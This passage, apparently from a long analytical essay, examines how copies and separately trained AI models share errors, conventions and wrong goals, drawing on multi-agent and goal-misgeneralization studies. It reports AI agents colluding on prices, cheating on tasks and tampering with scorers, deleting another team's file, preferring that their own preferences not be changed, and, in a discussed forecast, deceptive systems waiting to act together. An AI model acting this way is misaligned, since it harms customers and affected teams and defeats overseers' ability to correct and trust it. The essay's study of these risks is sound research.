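Question format also affects this limit. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When the models answered without seeing the options, there were ten questions that none of them got right. Some of the apparent room for improvement on multiple-choice tests probably comes from lucky guesses.

Below the limit, a panel can do better by examining the reasons for each answer. Yang and colleagues' method splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. Another model, the auditor, reads the steps leading up to a branch and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported side. Because agreement can mislead the auditor too, Yang and colleagues trained it on cases where counting supporters would not identify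 the right side.

Averaged across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions, this scored about 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting. On the GSM8K problems where only a minority of agents was right, the auditor chose the correct answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged the agents' complete answers. But it also overturned 2.7% of the correct majorities. At these rates, the auditor helps only if there is at least one problem with a correct minority for every 24 that the majority gets right.

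Stronger models leave fewer such problems. On GSM8K, the gain was 3.3–4.1 points for agents using a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but only 0.4–0.7 points for agents using a Qwen model with 7 billion. Yang and colleagues note that the auditor has little useful evidence when the chains of reasoning are nearly identical or all contain the same mistake.

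## Copies of one model working together

Jury theorems assume that voters decide separately, but agents that work together in an organisation usually read one another's messages, edit the same files and compete for the same computers. Communication lets one agent correct another's mistake, but it can also spread the mistake. When agents share a resource, similar choices can do harm even if each would be sensible on its own.

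### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents running the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

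Another group of agents had instructions to work together while each built something impressive. More than half of them chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than the copies in these experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and therefore different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The experiments show what happens when copies start with nearly identical contexts and differ by little except sampling randomness. No group of people did the same tasks, so the experiments don't measure how much more alike the agents are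 than people.

Copies can also divide up work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Some built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. The forum group had an advantage because it processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code that both groups covered, they found flaws at about the same rate for the amount of text processed. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so copies with the same weights found different flaws when they were organised differently.

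### Shared resources and prices

Unlike voters, who should all choose the right answer, users of a shared resource often do better by choosing differently. Suppose ten agents can use ten services, each of which can handle one agent. If all ten pick the same service, only one is served. If they pick at random, about 6.5 are served on average, and if someone assigns each agent a different service, all ten are served. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) measured a loss of this kind. Its agents received only correct information about the services, but they crowded into some and left capacity unused in others.

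The most extreme case comes from Anthropic, which asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. Making frequent requests is a reasonable tactic for one agent, but it fails when every agent uses it. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

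Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on the model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do so, agents that could talk to each other still settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

When agents set prices, similar behaviour can benefit them at their customers' expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

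### Facts that agents keep to themselves

Giving copies different documents can make their errors less correlated. But if the answer depends on combining the documents, the copies also have to tell one another what they have read. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to test how well people share information in this way. Every member of a group receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some facts that nobody else has. The right option becomes clear only when the members pool what they know.

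In Anthropic's version, four copies of a model discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Each model went through 400 discussions. In groups running Mythos 5, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for the other models. A coin toss would have been right half the time. When one agent had all the facts and decided alone, it was right nearly every time.

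*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap on 65 tasks with 15 models from four families. After discussion, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents that had all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Discussion was still better than an immediate vote, because agents chose the right option only 8–22% of the time before they talked, depending on the model.

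The main obstacle was getting the facts into the conversation. On 18 of the tasks, groups running GPT-4.1 were right 3.7% of the time. When the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. With a short procedure that did not force full disclosure, it reached 80%. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted.

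Human groups have the same difficulty, so it does not come from sharing weights. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. Li and colleagues also report that larger groups of agents gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But the groups of seven worked on only five tasks, which were different from those given to the groups of three, so the effect of size is uncertain.

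### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies how a population of copies comes to agree when neither option is correct. It uses the naming game, a long-standing method for studying how conventions arise. In this version, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's word and remembers its last five meetings. No agent has the goal of making the whole population agree, but populations nearly always reach agreement.

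The study covered eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. All agents in a population used the same model. Running thousands of agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated agents with those probabilities. Experiments with the models themselves gave closely matching results.

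An agent with an empty memory may already prefer one of the words. Interaction changed these preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them, so that populations chose the favoured word more often than a single agent would.
- It created a preference in populations whose agents started out neutral.
- It reversed others. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay".

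Testing one agent therefore doesn't show what a population will do. Individual agents from the four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

Larger populations settled more surely on one word. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", between which a single agent had no preference, the results were:

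| Agents in the population | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A vote could not produce this pattern. If each voter is equally likely to choose either word, Condorcet's formula gives each word a 50% chance of winning, however many people vote. The naming game can turn neutral agents into a biased population because their choices depend on what they remember. For example, agents might start neutral but lean towards one word after a few meetings in which the words did not match. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but luck averages out in a large one, so the outcome depends on which word the agents lean towards.

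The same averaging makes large juries reliable. In Condorcet's theorem, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. As the group in the naming game grows, it becomes almost certain to settle on the word the agents' habits favour, whether or not that word is better.

The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Below that size, a consensus may be due almost entirely to chance. For two word pairs, large populations of Llama agents often failed to agree. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that when a bias is weak, stronger adaptation among agents makes the outcome depend more on chance and less on the bias.

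"Bias" here means a preference between two words that work equally well in the game, not a harmful or misgeneralized goal. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for a gap between what single agents prefer and what the population chooses, and they distinguish this from a conflict with human values.

### Following the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied agents that can see the whole group's opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as mandatory versus voluntary voting and cats versus dogs. A typical simulation has 50 agents, all running the same model, and each holds one of the two opinions. The program picks an agent at random, shows it the others' current opinions and asks it which of the two it wants to support. The agent sees no arguments and has no memory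 of earlier rounds.

Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed the formula

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr),$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures their bias towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

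Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and that 90% of the agents hold the opinion they are biased against, so that $m = -0.8$. What happens next depends on the size of the bias:

| Bias $h$ | Chance of choosing the favoured opinion in an evenly split group | Chance when 90% hold the other opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 17% |

With the weak bias, only 6% of the agents asked will choose the favoured opinion. This is below its current 10% support, so its support shrinks and the group remains stuck. With the stronger bias, 17% choose it, so its support grows until it wins. A large group can get stuck only if $\beta$ is above 1 and the size of the bias is below

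$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}},$$

where $\mathrm{artanh}$ is the inverse of $\tanh$. For $\beta = 2$ the limit is about 0.27. With a bias of 0.1, the group settles on the favoured opinion if that opinion starts with more than about 40% support, and otherwise on the other one.

About 60% of the opinion pairs fell within this limit for Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The limit correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would move back to the favoured side. For example, Gemma agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first, but when only 10% supported the first at the start, nearly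 every group settled on the second. They chose renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting point.

In the magnet model, a stuck group takes longer to escape by chance when it has more agents. This is another reason a large group can be less reliable than Condorcet's theorem predicts, and it can happen without any error in the weights. Copies could start from a lopsided position if, for instance, most had just read the same misleading document.

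The experiment isolates the pull towards the majority, because the agents had nothing else to base their choices on. Agents that exchange reasons may resist it better. Also, most of the opinion pairs have no correct answer. Like Flint and colleagues, De Marzo and colleagues call an outcome misaligned when it goes against the agents' own preference, whether or not people would object to it.

### When no agent takes responsibility

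A team can also do worse than one of its members would alone, because each agent leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but doing both was impossible with the data provided. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

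Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about 5 points or less for two less capable ones. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they saw that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it because the fault lay outside their own part.

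Shared errors can't explain this gap, since the single agent had the same weights as the team. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. In a second task, building a news recommender, these behaviors explained much less of the gap, and they consistently accounted for part of it with only one model.

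Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The safety lead succeeded on the sepsis task, which is further evidence that divided responsibility caused much of the problem there.

### One-model groups compared with mixed groups

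Neither Anthropic nor Flint, De Marzo, Srinivasan and their colleagues compared groups of copies of one model with groups of different models, so their results show how copies behave together but not whether different models would have done better. Three other studies made that comparison.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed four models from different companies in markets with four sellers and no communication. Lee scored each market's profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopoly would earn:

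| Models setting the prices | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT score is negative because prices often rose so high that customers stopped buying. Mixed markets averaged 31% and one-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the average one-model market. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together colluded more than either model did alone, so sellers can match prices without having the same weights. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

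In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents reviewed code, job applications and scientific papers over five rounds. The spread of their scores usually fell to half or less, and it also shrank in groups that mixed different models. Some of this convergence may be useful learning, since working together reduced the total number of security flaws in the code by up to half. But certain flaws became more common in code that the reviewers rated as ready to use, and models from different families often missed the same ones. These failures persisted in mixed groups, although mixing could still make them somewhat weaker.

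In the job-application test, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the instruction ended, even when each agent ran a different model. Communication can therefore spread an error to models that would not have made it separately, which removes some of the benefit of using different models.

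The strongest evidence for mixing comes from problems with definite answers. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two agents with different models, instructions or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones. They used small models that are now well behind the best. In one test, groups drew on the same three models and differed only in whether their members had the same persona (an assigned role or character). The results suggest that debating instead of voting can help or hurt, depending on the task and the group. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, 16 agents with the same persona were right 89.7% of the time when they voted and 83.3% when they debated. On a set of science questions, pairs with the same persona were right 78.6% of the time when they voted and 84.9% when they debated.

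Agents running the same model can also have different instructions and information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with pairs of pricing agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with the same long-term goal set prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent's goal was only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. When a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one, the markup was 21%. These results support Anthropic's expectation that more varied contexts will make agents behave less alike. In these markets, a difference in context reduced collusion more than a difference in model size did.

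## Whether separately trained models acquire the same wrong goals

The shared errors described so far are mostly wrong answers and poor decisions, but a model can also acquire a wrong goal, which it may pursue skillfully. A misgeneralized goal fits the situations in training but differs from the intended goal in new ones. Copies of one model share such a goal because they share the weights that produce it. It is less clear whether separately trained models share it, because repeated training sometimes leads to the same wrong goal and sometimes doesn't.

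### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. It starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent could still avoid obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

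The reward was correct, but in training an agent that ran to the right would have earned as much as one that sought the coin, so the reward gave neither goal an advantage. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, even within one training run.

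Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to go for it in new levels.

### Voting among copies with a wrong goal

Suppose that copies of the CoinRun agent vote on whether to turn aside for a coin in the middle of a level. Each copy votes independently, with probability 0.9 of choosing to keep running right. The majority keeps running right 97.2% of the time with three copies and 99.9% of the time with nine. Voting therefore removes most of the accidental turns towards the coin, which a single copy would make 10% of the time.

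In a level like those in training, running right is correct, so the same vote of nine raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9%. A developer who tested only on familiar levels would conclude that voting made the system more reliable.

The example assumes that all the copies have the same context. A language model with the same weights can behave very differently in different contexts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line at the start of the instructions to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These are tentative results from one task.

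*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger experiment, also found that instructions affect how often models cheat. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when given no warning and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more often under the strict instructions, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form, such as probing the test's computer systems instead of searching the web for answers.

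Copies with different contexts can therefore disagree about whether to cheat, and good behaviour in one context is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. But a request that brings out a wrong goal in one copy will tend to do so in every copy that receives it.

### Repeating the training

Langosco and colleagues report that the CoinRun agent consistently learned the wrong goal across training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a separate replication in which the agent again learned to reach the end of the level. But when the training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in a third team's standard agent, but not in an agent trained by a different method. That agent kept learning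 in the new levels without any information about reward there.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports a very different result for language models. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times, each time continuing to train its existing weights on examples from MNLI, the dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the examples.

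All 100 models were right between 83.6% and 84.8% of the time on familiar kinds of sentence. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on examples of this kind ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the models, while random guessing would score 50%.

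| Test sentences | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The experiment shows that random choices in training can greatly change how a model handles new cases, even when its score on familiar ones hardly changes. But almost all of the models failed on passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", which they took to imply that the senators helped the managers.

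The models also made many of the same mistakes on familiar sentences. All 100 were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, although some of these had debatable labels. An average pair of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time, so one was right and the other wrong on at most 6.9% of examples, and their error correlation was at least about 0.74. The formula for the effective number of votes then gives fewer than 1.4 independent votes for all 100 models on these examples.

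A majority vote would not have fixed the failures on swapped sentences either. The right answer wins the vote on a sentence only if more than half of the models choose it. With an average accuracy of 19%, that can happen on fewer than 38% of the sentences. Accuracy varied widely among the retrained models, but most of them still got most of these sentences wrong.

The 100 training runs produced less variety than the range from 0% to 66% may suggest. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models fall into two groups on the word-overlap examples. One group made some use of grammar, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered list of words.

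### Why retraining scatters some goals and not others

The two experiments are compatible if some training tasks have one easy wrong solution and others have several that are about equally easy. In CoinRun, moving right may be so much easier to learn than recognising a coin that nearly every run learns to move right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's training had many equally attractive solutions, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determined which one a run reached.

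An earlier experiment by McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen supports this explanation. They trained six types of network, 100 times each, on examples that each fitted two different rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others learned different rules in different runs. Whether retraining changed the outcome depended on the type of network as well as the data.

Neither result transfers directly to today's leading models. The CoinRun agents were small networks that learned one game from the screen. The BERT models sorted sentences into categories, so they differed in a rule for answering rather than a goal. They also all started with the weights from BERT's original training. McCoy and colleagues thought the models might have varied even more if each run had repeated that training.

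Larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models of the same kind trained with different seeds. The larger models converged faster and ended up closer together than the smaller ones. But models with similar next-word probabilities may still treat new cases differently. The BERT models were also alike on familiar text, yet they treated new cases very differently.

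### Preferences that grow more alike

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also compared what separately trained language models prefer. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply with A or B, so the researchers repeated each question with the options in the opposite order to cancel any preference for one letter.

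They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers. Each utility has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of preferring outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal probability function used earlier for votes. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model prefers $x$ about 92% of the time.

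Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists of utilities for every pair of models. More capable models tended to have more similar utilities, including across different model families. Most models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals were also closely clustered. The researchers suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text, but did not test this by varying the training text.

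Part of the trend could arise because more capable models answer more consistently. Suppose that every model's utilities are the sum of the same underlying preferences, with variance 1, and independent noise with variance $N$. The correlation between two models is then $1/(1+N)$, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as $N$ falls from 1 to 0.25, even though the underlying preferences stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues did find that weaker models were less decisive and contradicted themselves more often. The similarity between capable models would still be real, but weaker models would already share the same preferences, obscured by noise.

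Similar preferences are a problem only if they are wrong. More capable models assigned lower utility to gaining power by force, as developers would want. But they also assigned lower utility to outcomes in which their own preferences had changed. If that preference affected how models act, it could make several companies' models harder to correct for the same reason.

### Objections to forced choices

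Mazeika and colleagues' results implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model had to answer A or B and couldn't express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether such findings depend on the missing neutral option. It compared a four-point scale, which had no midpoint, with a five-point scale whose midpoint meant that the lives had equal value. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, as Mazeika and colleagues' method had, but the pattern of answers was significantly different when the model could choose the midpoint.

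*Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same weakness in 24 models. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these answers may be evasive, since developers train models to avoid taking sides. But "depends" can be the best answer to a moral question that leaves out important details.

The forced choices are predictable, though. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to some of the choices of seven newer models and predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But a consistent ranking is not the same as a goal, and the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behavior. Mazeika and colleagues found a partial link. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option that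 their fitted utilities ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

These objections weaken the claim that models have strong shared values more than the claim that models are growing alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found growing similarity on a task that did not force models to choose between two options. The study compared the sentences that 18 models picked from 120 web documents with those readers had highlighted for their own purposes. The median agreement between two models was 0.093, compared with 0.040 between readers. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did. Two models from 2024 had an agreement of 0.056, and two from 2026 had 0.178.

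Choosing which sentences matter is closer to a value judgment than answering an exam question is, but it is still weak evidence of what a model would try to achieve as an agent. Also, 28 of the 153 pairs of models agreed less than readers did.

### The same fine-tuning data in different models

A more direct test is to give different base models the same harmful training and compare the results. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which come from different companies.

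Fine-tuning separately built models on the same narrow, flawed dataset can push them towards similar misbehaviour, although not equally far. A developer who does this with two companies' models therefore can't assume that they will go wrong in unrelated ways, but a similar tendency could still show up on different questions in each model.

To check this, researchers would have to give all the fine-tuned models the same new tasks and record which tasks each model fails. In the tasks described in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a single prompt explains the job, how it will be scored and which commands are available, and the model replies with a list of commands. This format makes it easy to compare different models' choices.

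### Different cheating rates

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It gives each model's share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one example. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Results for some of the models were:

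| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which includes Fable 5.2's rate and nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, which is good evidence that training on broadly similar text does not give all models the same tendency to cheat. The spread among Google's models also shows that one developer's models can differ as much as models from different companies.

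How often a model cheats depends on the test. On a benchmark that peralice helped to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but Gray Swan measured equal rates for the two models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It attributes this to post-training that suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly.

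Nearly all models seem to have some tendency to cheat. All but one of the 22 models Kouremetis tested cheated when their instructions contained no warning. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. The institute's program for detecting cheating can miss cases, so its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the figures as lower bounds.

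Cheating is not always a sign of a misgeneralized goal, which Langosco and colleagues distinguish from a badly specified reward. Their CoinRun agent scored poorly in the new levels because it ignored the coin. An agent that tampers with its scorer may score very well, and if its training rewarded such tricks, its goal did not misgeneralize. In both cases, the agent learns a goal that its developer did not intend.

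### Why different rates can hide the same failures

A cheating rate shows how often a model fails, not when. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Suppose that both face the same large set of tasks. These rates are compatible with any of the following:

| How the failures overlap | Tasks on which both cheat |
|---|---|
| Never on the same task | 0% |
| As often as chance | 4.1% |
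| Every task on which Gemini cheats is also one on which Grok cheats | 8.0% |

In the last case, the two models could have the same wrong goal, with Gemini needing a stronger incentive to act on it. Equal cheating rates are just as uninformative, because Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could cheat on the same 4.1% of tasks or on entirely different ones.

The error correlation doesn't fully solve the problem, because very different rates limit how high it can be. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only on tasks where Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated, the correlation between them would be

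$$\frac{0.008-0.008\times0.628}{\sqrt{0.008\times0.992\times0.628\times0.372}} \approx 0.07.$$

This is the highest value that their rates allow, yet it is close to what independent failures would give. When two models' rates are this unequal, it is more useful to measure how often the worse model cheats on the tasks where the better one does. That figure would be 100% here, compared with 62.8% if the failures were unrelated.

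Gray Swan publishes its results for each model in each test environment, according to Faisal, so researchers could check whether different models cheat in the same environments. This overlap wouldn't be enough to show that the models share a goal, because some environments may make cheating easier for every model. To test for a shared goal, researchers would need to change what cheating achieves, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin, and see whether the models still make the same choices.

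## Whether different wrong goals offset each other

When a group averages its guesses, those that are too high cancel those that are too low. Wrong goals might cancel similarly, keeping an organisation that uses several developers' models closer to its intended goal than any one model would. Whether this happens depends on how much the goals differ and on how the organisation combines the models' work. Copies of one model can't offset each other, and there is a well-known argument that most advanced AI systems will be close to copies.

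### A forecast that AI systems will be alike

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger predicted that the advanced AI systems in use at any one time will be very similar, especially in alignment, which is how well a system's goals match the intended ones. Nearly all of them will be aligned, or nearly all misaligned. The forecast doesn't require sudden progress or a single dominant company. Hubinger gave these reasons:

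- Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. An organisation that can train one can also run many copies, which is much cheaper than training a separate model for each job.
- Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that model than to train their own.
- The few that do compete, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign system, will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run costs so much.
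- Developers will use their AI to help build its successors. An aligned system that is good at this work should produce aligned successors, while a misaligned one could pass on its own goals.

Smaller developers who take more risks will eventually be able to build something equivalent. Hubinger expected the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that this would matter little.

If the forecast is right, people with aligned AI will rarely have to compete or bargain with misaligned AI, because the two will seldom exist at the same time. Systems with nearly the same weights should also find it easy to cooperate, which would make disasters from conflict between AIs less likely. But if the systems are deceptive, they could all wait and then act together, so people would have no early failure to learn from. Almost everything would then depend on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

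### Replies to the forecast

One critic replied that developers may use nearly the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on very different examples, and expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning. The critic still expected most systems to be similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them so. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only points it at a task, and that the system already either tries to do what people ask or has some other goal. Hubinger thought this would apply to models that coherently pursue a goal of their own, but was unsure.

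A later experiment by Betley and colleagues is evidence against this answer for current models, because fine-tuning on insecure code made some of them malicious in unrelated conversations. It doesn't show what would happen to a model with a more firmly established goal.

Systems could also be equally misaligned but have different wrong goals. Hubinger expected the goals to be similar, because a training process favours substitute goals that are simple or quick to compute, and would favour roughly the same ones each time. The goals might look random to people and still vary little between training runs. The experiments in the previous section support this expectation for CoinRun but not for BERT.

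The critic's other main objection was that similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. Humans are very similar and still fight. Even identical systems can conflict if each one's preferences refer to itself. For example, two copies that each want their own user to win a contract are rivals, even though their goals would be described in the same words. Hubinger accepted that AI systems serving different users would have such preferences, but thought the most dangerous bargaining would be between aligned and misaligned systems. Disputes between people who each have an aligned assistant seemed less likely to involve extreme threats.

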